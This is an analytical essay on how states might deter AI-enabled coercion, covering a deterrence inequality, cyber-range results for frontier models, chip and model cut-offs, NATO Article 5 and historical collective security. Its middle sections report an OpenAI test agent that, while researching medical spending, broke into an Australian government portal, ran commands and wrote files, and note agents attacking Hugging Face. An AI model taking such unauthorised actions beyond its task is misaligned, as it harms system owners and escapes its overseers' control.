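# Deterring AI-Enabled Coercion: Alliances, Coalitions, Neutrality and Bilateral Safeguards Among States

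## What AI-enabled coercion is and what it takes to deter it

AI-enabled coercion is the use, threatened use or withholding of advanced artificial intelligence to make another state do something it would otherwise refuse. A government might threaten to black out a neighbour's cities by cyberattack unless the neighbour gives up a disputed island, or to cut off the AI models that an ally's banks and ministries run on unless the ally drops a tariff. The subject grew out of several American companies' plans to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes that the United States might acquire such systems well before anyone else, and that a small early lead could compound into a much larger one. Other governments would then want ways to keep the leader from using its advantage to coerce them, such as alliances,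 coalitions, guaranteed access to AI, neutrality, pledges of restraint and mutual threats.

Coercion, unlike conquest, leaves the target a choice. The coercer attaches a demand to a harm and promises to spare the target if it complies. A cyberattack or a company's withdrawal from a foreign market becomes coercion when a government makes the harm depend on whether the target makes a concession. Without such a demand, the cyberattack is sabotage or war, and the withdrawal is a business decision.

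Deterrence tries to keep a state from acting by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For example, an electricity company that can rebuild its control systems from backups in a day gives an attacker little leverage. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty in response, such as sanctions or a counter-attack. Punishment works only alongside assurance, a promise that a state which holds back will not be penalised anyway. The threat of sanctions will not deter a government that expects them whatever it does. Both threats and promises must be credible, and Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it.

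### When a state presses its demand

A single inequality holds these ideas together and gives a yardstick for any proposed arrangement. A state presses its demand when

qV − rC > −a

V is the value of the concession, and q is the chance of getting it. C is the penalty other states would impose in response, and r is the chance that they respond. The left side is what the state expects to gain or lose by pressing. The a on the right is the penalty it expects even if it holds back. Denial lowers q, punishment raises r or C, and assurance lowers a.

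Suppose a state is deciding whether to press another for a concession worth 100, which it has a 60% chance of getting. A response would do it harm worth 100. If the state puts the chance of a response at 50% and expects no penalty for holding back, pressing is worth 60 − 50 = 10, so it presses. If the chance of a response rises to 70%, pressing is worth 60 − 70 = −10, so it holds back. But if the state then comes to expect a penalty of 20 even if it holds back, holding back is worth −20 while pressing is still worth −10, so it presses again. The threat of a response is as strong as before, but it no longer deters the state, because holding back no longer avoids a penalty.

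| Case (V = 100 throughout) | q | r | C | a | Pressing | Holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response uncertain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Presses |
| Response likelier | 0.6 | 0.7 | 100 | 0 | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| Holding back no longer safe | 0.6 | 0.7 | 100 | 20 | −10 | −20 | Presses |
| AI improves the odds of success | 0.8 | 0.7 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Presses |
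| AI softens the response | 0.6 | 0.7 | 80 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Presses |

Rearranging the terms shows that deterrence requires r, the chance of a response, to be at least (qV + a)/C. In the example, this threshold is 0.6 when a is zero and 0.8 when a is 20. If qV + a is larger than C, greater resolve cannot deter, because even a guaranteed response (r = 1) falls below the threshold.

The numbers are invented and the inequality is simplified. All five quantities are the coercer's estimates, which may be wrong. The inequality also treats q and r as separate, although a target that expects help will hold out longer, and it assumes that a state that presses avoids the penalty a. A cautious leader would give a small chance of catastrophe more weight than simple multiplication does. The inequality is still useful for showing which quantities an arrangement is meant to change and where AI could undo its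 effect.

AI may raise q by making attacks easy enough to run against many targets at once, or by making the target dependent on something the coercer can switch off. It may lower r because states hesitate to respond when they cannot tell who attacked or when their own economies depend on the offender's models. And it may shrink C if it helps the coercer defend itself against retaliation, including missiles. But in its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, describes frontier AI as a help to defenders as well as attackers. A state lowers q if it uses AI to find and fix its weaknesses before an attacker can exploit them.

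### Cyberattack on essential systems

Four channels of coercion should be considered separately because the evidence for them is so uneven: cyberattack on essential systems, withdrawal of models or chips, influence operations, and military superiority. Cyberattack has been measured far more than the others, and much of that work comes from AISI.

AISI gives a model a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and records whether the model can break through it unaided. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises of a kind that no model could complete a year earlier. By May a newer version had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.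 Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. It matters more for coercion because such systems run power stations and waterworks. In both ranges the attacker began with a foothold in the network and faced no defenders.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can finish with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. There are only six tasks at the longest end of the test set, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the trend.

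The strongest result came on 1 December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy imitates a company with sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no attack route planted by its designers, and it has real security controls, including encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on each machine. The models started with network access but no login. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the top administrator account in the research network, which would give them control of its Windows machines.

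GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11, with one more run lost to an unrelated fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

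Some caveats make this result more relevant to coercion between states, and others make it less so. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the training and monitoring that make a public model refuse such work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into cyberattack in the company's own tests. That is a real barrier to an ordinary criminal, but a government that has the developer's cooperation can have the safeguards removed, so the result without them is the relevant one here.

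Other caveats do weaken the case. No security team watched the network for intruders, human or automated. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start, so the runs are weak evidence of whether they could break in from outside. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could slip past a capable security team. He nonetheless thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, Help Net Security reports. He added, in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive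 Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests on real software and hardware, but neither model solved any challenge in the top, "Elite" class. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%.

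The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. In its annual report, the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The NCSC also says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing their aims.

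By late 2026 there is good evidence that a frontier model can take over a fairly well-secured, unwatched network for the price of a hotel room. Coercion also requires doing lasting harm in systems whose operators are fighting back, and being able to stop the harm when the target gives in. No test has measured whether a model can do this, or measured q, the chance that a government under such an attack concedes. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, which would give many more states this capability and make it harder to tell which of them had used it.

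### Withdrawal of models or chips

A state can also coerce another by cutting off its supply of AI models or chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a nation's economic power may come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. They compare chips to uranium in the nuclear age, when whoever secured uranium could set rules for everyone else. If they are right, a state that buys its models and chips abroad gives its suppliers a way to coerce it. The suspension of foreign access to models in June 2026 showed that such access can be cut off.

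Cutting off a state's access to AI models differs from a cyberattack in ways that affect deterrence. The supplier does not break into anything and can describe the cut-off as an export rule, so other states have weaker grounds for responding and r is lower. Attribution is not a problem, because the target knows who cut it off. How much damage a cut-off would do is still conjecture. It depends on how heavily the target's economy relies on the models and how quickly the target could switch to another supplier or to a model it runs itself. If the target has a good substitute, the cut-off is only an inconvenience and q falls towards zero.

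The supplier must also be able to command its own companies, because they own the models. Patell and Guest expect the gap between company and state to narrow through procurement or closer ties. They cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

### Influence operations

There is very little evidence on coercion through influence operations. Patell and Guest list "immaculately designed influence operations" with wonder weapons and devastating cyberattacks among the capabilities that sole possession of powerful AI might allow, but they call these capabilities speculative. Secretly persuading another country's voters also does not fit the concept of coercion well, because it changes what the country wants rather than overriding it. Influence operations count as coercion only when a government openly or privately threatens to stir up a rival's public,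 or uses such a campaign to punish the rival's leaders for refusing a demand. Such a threat would be hard to answer, since proof of who ran the campaign would come late, if at all.

### Military superiority

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They suggest this could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or new generations of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance too, and could impose its will on every rival. Possible routes include sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose missile submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop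 a retaliatory strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities, and none has been publicly tested the way AISI has tested cyberattack. Subnuclear dominance is less exotic and probably matters more for coercion, since most states have no nuclear weapons, and even a nuclear-armed state could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war over a crippled port. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a nearer danger, that AI in the nuclear domain could upset stability in several ways, including miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. These hazards arise from both sides' weapons, whoever is ahead, and they make military coercion riskier than the coercer may suppose.

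### Whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible

The idea of a strategic monopoly raises the most contested question in this field, which is whether AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state can impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Such a state has driven C in the inequality close to zero and q close to 1. If it faces no penalty for holding back, it then gains more by pressing any demand worth making, and no alliance or coalition could deter it by punishment.

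Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility seriously because they think superintelligence would be vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They describe it as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", so any list of weapons we can conceive of now would be incomplete. If only one state had superintelligence, it might overwhelm the others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

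The obstacle is nuclear retaliation. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming strike would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines, so that whatever remained could not do unacceptable damage. He thinks AI-assisted research could make this practical. Coates, whose forthcoming work Patell and Guest draw on for their definition, concludes that it is unlikely, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

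Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* and then in an interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours. Their central point is that an attacker could not be confident of success, because no one can rehearse a first strike or a malware campaign against the real target. The attacker would be risking its own cities on an untested plan. Rodriguez, the interviewer, summarises them as seeing a cyberattack on the networks that link leaders to their weapons as the most plausible way to paralyse a nuclear response. But some states have systems designed to launch even with those networks down. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, even a strike that was 95% effective would fail, because it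 would leave 50 warheads in an arsenal of 1,000.

An attacker's odds of success also fall with each kind of target it must defeat. If it has a 95% chance against each of silos, launchers, submarines and command systems, its chance of succeeding against all four is about 81%. This calculation assumes that the four problems are independent. Those who believe in a decisive advantage can fairly reply that a superintelligence that solved one might well have solved the others. But such a system would have to be far beyond anything AISI has tested, and the attacker still could not rehearse the attack.

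Winter-Levy and Lalwani also note that the United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, and they attribute this to ethical, political and normative constraints. One case is weak evidence of how another government would behave. Their technical argument is stronger, and it shifts the burden of proof onto those who expect a decisive advantage soon. It is much less reassuring to a state without nuclear weapons, or to one facing a demand too small to justify using them, which a rival could press without a decisive advantage.

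### Why the fear of it matters anyway

Belief in a decisive advantage may cause a war if enough people share it, even if nobody can attain that advantage. Patell and Guest call the extreme case, in which a state uses such an advantage to destroy another country's sovereignty, "trampling". A government that expected to be trampled might strike first and accept a risk of nuclear escalation as the lesser evil. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers, but they still count preventive war among the main dangers of racing. They find it most plausible where the leader cannot credibly promise to hold back.

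When the penalty a is large, even a small suspicion can lead a rival to attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is one chance in five that a decisive advantage is possible, one in two that the leader will get it if so, and one in two that the leader would then use it to trample others. The combined chance of being trampled is 5%, so if the rival would lose 1,000 by being trampled, it expects to lose 50 by waiting. Suppose also that sabotaging the leader's data centres would certainly end the danger, with an expected loss of 40 from retaliation. The rival then attacks, even though it gains nothing else by doing so, because it expects to lose less than by waiting.

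There is some historical reason to take the risk of preventive attack seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that preventive attack is tempting than that it is likely. Researchers disagree widely about the odds. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

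States are likely to misjudge a rival's AI capabilities because they are hard to observe. A nuclear test leaves traces that a rival can detect, but an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that neither side's intelligence would probably be good enough to tell when the other had reached superintelligence. Rivals may also mistake a company's work for a state project. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers read it as a sign of American state power, according to work by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite.

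Reassurance can also make sabotage the worse choice in this example, even if the rival is still not certain that the leader is harmless. If the rival comes to think the chance that the leader would trample others is one in five instead of one in two, its expected loss from waiting falls from 50 to 20. That is less than the loss of 40 from sabotage, even though the rival's view of the technology has not changed.

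## Defensive alliances against AI-enabled attack

A defensive alliance is a treaty in which states promise to help any member that is attacked. It deters a coercer mainly by raising r, the chance that other states respond, and C, the harm their response would do. The best-known example is the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which 12 European and North American countries founded in 1949. Under Article 5 of its treaty, the members agree to treat an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all, and each agrees to assist the victim with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

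Before acting on that promise, the allies have to agree that an armed attack took place, establish who carried it out, and decide to respond. Suppose a coercer thinks each step has a 90% chance of going against it, given that the earlier ones did. Then r, the chance of a response, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In the earlier example, the coercer had a 60% chance of winning a concession worth 100 and would lose 100 if there was a response. Pressing is therefore worth 60 − 73 = −13, so the coercer holds back. If the allies' chance of establishing who carried out the attack drops to 70%, r falls to 57%. Pressing is then worth 3, so the coercer presses. The figures are invented, but they show why doubt about one step can stop a pact from deterring an attack even if its members are otherwise resolute.

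### What counts as an armed attack

The North Atlantic Treaty does not define an armed attack. Members decide case by case what counts as one, as NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025) explains, and they do not limit the term to open strikes by another state's forces. They have invoked Article 5 only once, after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in September 2001.

NATO brought cyberattacks under Article 5, its collective defence clause, in stages. In 2007 cyberattacks paralysed much of Estonia, a NATO member, during a dispute over a Soviet-era war memorial, and most Western experts suspected the Kremlin. In 2014 NATO's leaders agreed that a large-scale cyberattack on one member could count as an attack on all, according to Fox Business' *NATO: Cyber Attack Could Trigger Military Response*, but they set no level of damage at which this would happen. In Breaking Defense's *NATO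 hews to strategic ambiguity on cyber deterrence* (2014), the NATO official Sorin Ducaru defended the omission, saying that Article 5 "was never designed to be triggered by a certain threshold" and that NATO's founders had never contemplated the one case in which members used it.

If an alliance does not specify how much damage would bring in its members, an attacker cannot be sure of staying just below that level. But a reluctant ally can always argue that the damage was too small.

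An attacker can also try to stay under any threshold by doing many small harms instead of one large one. NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) recognised that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) judged the word "cumulative" the most important change in the text. It lets the allies add up incidents that would not be grave enough alone.

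AI makes that change more important and harder to apply. If a model can take over a company's network for $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the British tests, a long campaign of small attacks costs very little. Defenders then have to show that a hospital's lost records in one country and a stalled port in another belong to the same campaign. If the attacker's model varies its methods from target to target, the technical traces may do little to connect them. NATO's 2025 guide lists significant cyberattacks and other "hybrid" attacks (hostile acts outside conventional warfare) as possible armed attacks, but it contains no separate test for AI. Members would presumably judge an AI-run attack by its damage, like any other.

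NATO's Article 5 does not cover a supplier withdrawing its models or chips, because a refusal to sell is not an armed attack, even if it does serious harm. Nor does it cover a threat that has not been carried out, and a coercer who succeeds never has to carry out the threat. In both cases the victim can ask for consultations under Article 4, which NATO members hold whenever one of them believes its territorial integrity, political independence or security is threatened, but consulting does not commit any member to act. The pact can still weaken a threat indirectly, because threatening to black out a city is less believable if doing so would bring in the allies.

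### Who did it, and on whose orders

NATO leaves its members to decide who is to blame for an attack. Its 2021 communiqué describes attribution as "a sovereign national prerogative". After hackers compromised Microsoft's Exchange email servers that year, NATO did not accuse anyone itself, but acknowledged that members such as Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had blamed China. A reluctant ally can therefore easily decline to accept other members' attribution.

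The victim of coercion usually knows who is behind the attack, because a state that wants a concession has to tell its victim what it wants. Proving it to others is harder, because the coercer can make its demand in private and deny everything in public. The allies must then decide whether to risk a war on evidence that the victim, or one large intelligence service, chooses to show them.

Dhar argues in *The Algorithm and the Alliance* that AI will strain attribution through the number of incidents, because a process that takes weeks is good enough when incidents are rare but fails when they happen daily. His opinion piece contains no data, and defenders can also use AI to sift evidence faster. But governments can automate forensic work more easily than the decision to accuse another state, so attribution would probably remain a bottleneck.

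Autonomous agents raise a further doubt, about whether anyone ordered the act at all. Australia had to deal with that doubt in 2026.

### The Medicare portal breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an AI agent OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. The agent then turned to a portal where Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics.

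The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this access to read some of the portal's internal code and configuration, list the server's files, and write a small test file. The harm was slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, and that OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached patient records.

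The government took three months to find out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber security centre | 88 |
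| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI found it only by searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" in a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company attributed the further delay before its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

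Australia is not in NATO. Its defence treaty with the United States, the ANZUS pact of 1951, commits each party to act against the common danger if another suffers an armed attack in the Pacific. The breach does not fit the treaty in any respect. Reading files on a statistics server is not an armed attack, even if the incidents are counted together. Nobody made a demand. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that its models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to", but the published accounts give no sign that Washington ordered this. In international law, a private company's act generally counts as a state's own only if the state directed or controlled it, or adopted it afterwards. Australia would also be seeking help from the government that has authority over OpenAI.

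Canberra therefore treated the breach as a matter for police and regulators. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government's task force was to advise on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. By the end of September, the government had not determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government was also expected to make companies report rogue agents.

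That was a reasonable way to handle an accident by a friendly country's company. The same incident would be much harder to handle if the company were from a rival country. A hostile government could order an intrusion and blame a runaway agent, and after 2026 the excuse is plausible. A government could also mistake a real accident for an attack and retaliate. The agent's instructions and activity log would settle the matter, but the developer holds both, and an alliance investigating a rival's company would probably never see them.

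Article 5 does not require that a state be behind an attack, since NATO invoked it after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, but the allies still need someone to punish. They could announce in advance that they will hold a state answerable for serious harm by AI agents run on its territory, whoever gave the orders. They would then not have to prove intent. The rule would also expose the United States more than most, because so many of the leading developers are American and Washington would have to accept responsibility for their accidents.

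### Deciding and responding

The treaty sets no procedure for invoking Article 5. The duty to help arises when a member has suffered an armed attack and asks for help or consents to it. The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, meets to discuss whether the case qualifies. In 2001 the Council agreed within 24 hours that Article 5 would apply if the attack proved to have come from abroad. On 2 October, 20 days later, it confirmed that Article 5 applied, after hearing the results of the investigation. In 20 days, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its median pace of 15.4 hours, could finish the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range about 31 times in a row, and copies running in parallel could attack many networks at once.

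The delay matters less for punishment than this comparison suggests. A penalty that arrives a month late still deters an attacker that expected it. But slow consultation leaves the victim without collective help during the attack, when the coercer's pressure is greatest. A government whose hospitals have no power may give in before the Council has heard the evidence. It may then not want to ask for help, and Article 5 does not apply without its request or consent.

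Allies could approve some responses in advance. Approving retaliation in advance would be dangerous, because a quick counter-attack might hit the wrong state or answer an accident with an act of war. Sending specialists or lending computing capacity does little harm if allies have misjudged what happened. NATO's 2021 communiqué already contains a modest version of this, an offer to send "counter hybrid support" teams to a member at any stage of a hostile campaign, although the Council must first decide to send them.

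Each ally chooses what it contributes. When NATO's founders drafted Article 5, the Europeans wanted the United States to commit itself to sending forces automatically. It refused, which is why the article commits each ally to "such action as it deems necessary." The help the United States received after the September 11 attacks included shared intelligence, overflight rights, access to ports, and seven radar aircraft that patrolled American skies for seven months. NATO's 2021 communiqué adds that the response to a cyberattack need not be confined to cyberspace. This helps to raise C, since an ally with few hackers may have a strong navy or a large market to close. But the 32 allies decide separately how much to do, and the coercer may guess that most will be cautious.

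The 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan is narrower than NATO's. It covers an armed attack on either party in the territories that Japan administers, and each party declares that it would act to meet the common danger in line with its own constitution. In 2019 the two governments stated that a cyberattack could in certain circumstances count as an armed attack, which, as in NATO, they would decide case by case. They can act faster than NATO because only two governments have to agree, but Japan depends on a single ally. France or Poland could still act if the United States stayed out of a crisis over Estonia, whereas the treaty with Japan commits no other country to help.

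### Abandonment and entrapment

Alliance scholars call Japan's worry abandonment, the fear that an ally will not help when an attack comes. Entrapment is the fear of being drawn into an ally's war over interests one does not share. The political scientist Glenn Snyder observed in 1984 that reducing one tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself firmly to an ally to secure its help will find it harder to stay out of that ally's quarrels.

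Both dangers grow when one member holds nearly all the AI capability. Suppose five allies could each punish an attacker severely enough to deter it, and each has a 50% chance of acting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If only one of them has the means, the chance is 50%. Real allies influence one another, so the true gap is smaller, but a coercer facing a lopsided alliance still has only one government to frighten or buy off. That government may also need its allies less if AI gives it better missile defences and better intelligence of its own, because bases in their territory would be less useful to it.

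Allies risk entrapment because a rival afraid of the leader's AI project may consider sabotage or a preventive attack, and some of the data centres, radar stations and chip factories the project depends on may be in allied countries. The allies would then share the danger of a race whose pace they do not set. They might also have to take the leader's word for how a crisis began, if only the leader had the systems to analyse what happened.

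The leader also fears that a small ally confident of protection will provoke a stronger neighbour. Its freedom to choose its response under Article 5 helps guard against that, but also adds to the small ally's fear of abandonment. In the past, a worried ally could build up its own forces or look for another protector. But most countries cannot develop their own frontier AI, and the obvious alternative protector is China.

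### When the protector is the coercer

An alliance offers its members the least protection when the demand comes from their protector. The wording of Article 5 does not exclude attacks by a member, but in practice the Council decides by consensus, so the accused member could block any joint finding. The others could still act individually, but they would be facing their strongest ally. If the protector instead cut off access to its AI models, there would be no armed attack to trigger Article 5. In this case, r in the inequality is close to zero.

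The protector can also pressure an ally in a way that an outsider cannot, by making its protection against other states conditional on the ally meeting its demands. An ally that relies on the same state for both defence and AI risks losing both at once.

A protector can withdraw a shared AI tool faster than most governments could replace it, as the United States showed in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction. The account mentions no demand on the countries affected, so this was not coercion.

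A protector is restrained less by the treaty than by what it wants from its allies: bases, intelligence, markets and support against its rivals. It would lose some of these if its allies came to see it as a threat. Winter-Levy and his colleagues suggest that some middle powers, influential states that cannot match the United States or China in AI, seek a position in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. A country that makes essential chip equipment can do this, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

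### Help given before an attack

A common reply to these doubts is that allies should rely less on promises to fight and more on defences they build together beforehand. Article 3 of the NATO treaty provides for this by committing members to develop their capacity to resist attack through "self-help and mutual aid". In the Cyber Defence Pledge, NATO leaders reaffirmed their national responsibility under that article to strengthen the defences of their own networks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together than apart.

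Allies could share AI defences, such as a model that searches every member's software for flaws and a system that passes warnings from one member's networks to the rest within minutes. Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), assesses that AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders.

Shared defences work by lowering q, the coercer's chance of getting what it wants. In the example at the start of this section, doubt about who was responsible had cut r to 57%, and the coercer pressed. If better defences reduce q from 60% to 50%, pressing is worth 50 − 57 = −7, so the coercer holds back even though the allies are no more resolute than before.

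Denial also works when nobody knows who is responsible for an attack. Repairing a server keeps out a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or a runaway AI agent. If Services Australia had fixed the flaw in its portal first, OpenAI's agent could not have used it, and nobody would have had to work out who was responsible.

The same case shows that a tool can do little alone. The portal was outdated. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and even with a description of the flaw, staff did not confirm it until the fifth day after the email was sent. A model that searches for weaknesses would produce many more such reports. An agency needs people to read them, test the repairs and replace systems too old to fix, so an ally that receives the model without the staff gains little. Money also helps, and The Queenslander reports that OpenAI has offered Australia credits from a $1 billion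 fund that is meant to protect essential services and had until then mainly supported work in the United States.

Shared defences free an ally from its protector only to the extent that they would survive the protector's withdrawal. The ally would keep repairs already made, trained staff, and any model whose weights, the file of numbers that makes it up, are stored on the ally's own machines. But a model that runs on an American company's servers can become unavailable overnight, as Mythos did, and an attacker might wait for a quarrel between allies before striking. An ally that relies on such a service has exchanged a promise to fight for a promise to keep supplying. The new promise is easier to believe because keeping it does not put the protector's own cities at risk, but the protector can break it with a single export order.

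Giving an ally the model's weights would end its dependence on the provider, but a model that finds flaws for repair could also be used to find flaws to attack, and each additional copy could be stolen. The provider would therefore be most reluctant to share the weights with allies that have weak security, which are often the ones that most need the help. Having a copy also would not protect an ally against a missile, or against losing the other models and chips its economy depends on.

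## Coalitions that penalise any state crossing an agreed line

An alliance gives its members little help against their own protector. Collective security is meant to provide that help. States agree on a rule and promise to act together against any of them that breaks it, however powerful or friendly. If they keep that promise, the chance of a response, r, is as high when a superpower breaks the rule as when any other state does.

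Members of an alliance usually share a rival, and they defend a partner whose fall would endanger them too. Collective security is more demanding because members must penalise any state that crosses the agreed line. Norway, for example, might have to close its market to the United States, on which it relies for defence, over a breach that harmed only Kenya. It would do so only if it valued the rule more than its relations with Washington.

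Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions and can authorise force. Either decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but it can still vote on sanctions or force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can therefore each block any Council penalty against themselves or a country they want to shield. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions. A coalition against either power would have to work outside the Council.

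### Abyssinia and Kuwait

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, tried collective security against a major power after Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. Under the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises had committed an act of war against all the others. Within days, about 50 members agreed that Italy had done this. They stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods and selling it arms. But they went on selling it oil, coal and steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

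Britain and France held back because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Italy much of Abyssinia, and abandoned the plan only after the press revealed it. The United States had never joined the League, and its oil exports to Italy rose during the war. Italian troops took Abyssinia's capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. Nearly every member had responded, but the harm their response did (C) was too small to stop Italy.

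Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 drew a much stronger response. Within four days the Security Council had ordered a trade embargo, and in November it authorised force if Iraq did not leave by 15 January 1991. A coalition of more than 30 countries drove Iraq out by the end of February. The Council could act because no permanent member shielded Iraq. The Soviet Union, long Iraq's main arms supplier, voted for force, and China abstained. The United States sent more than 500,000 troops, which made the coalition's victory possible. Washington also rewarded states that helped, forgiving Egypt roughly $7 billion of military debt.

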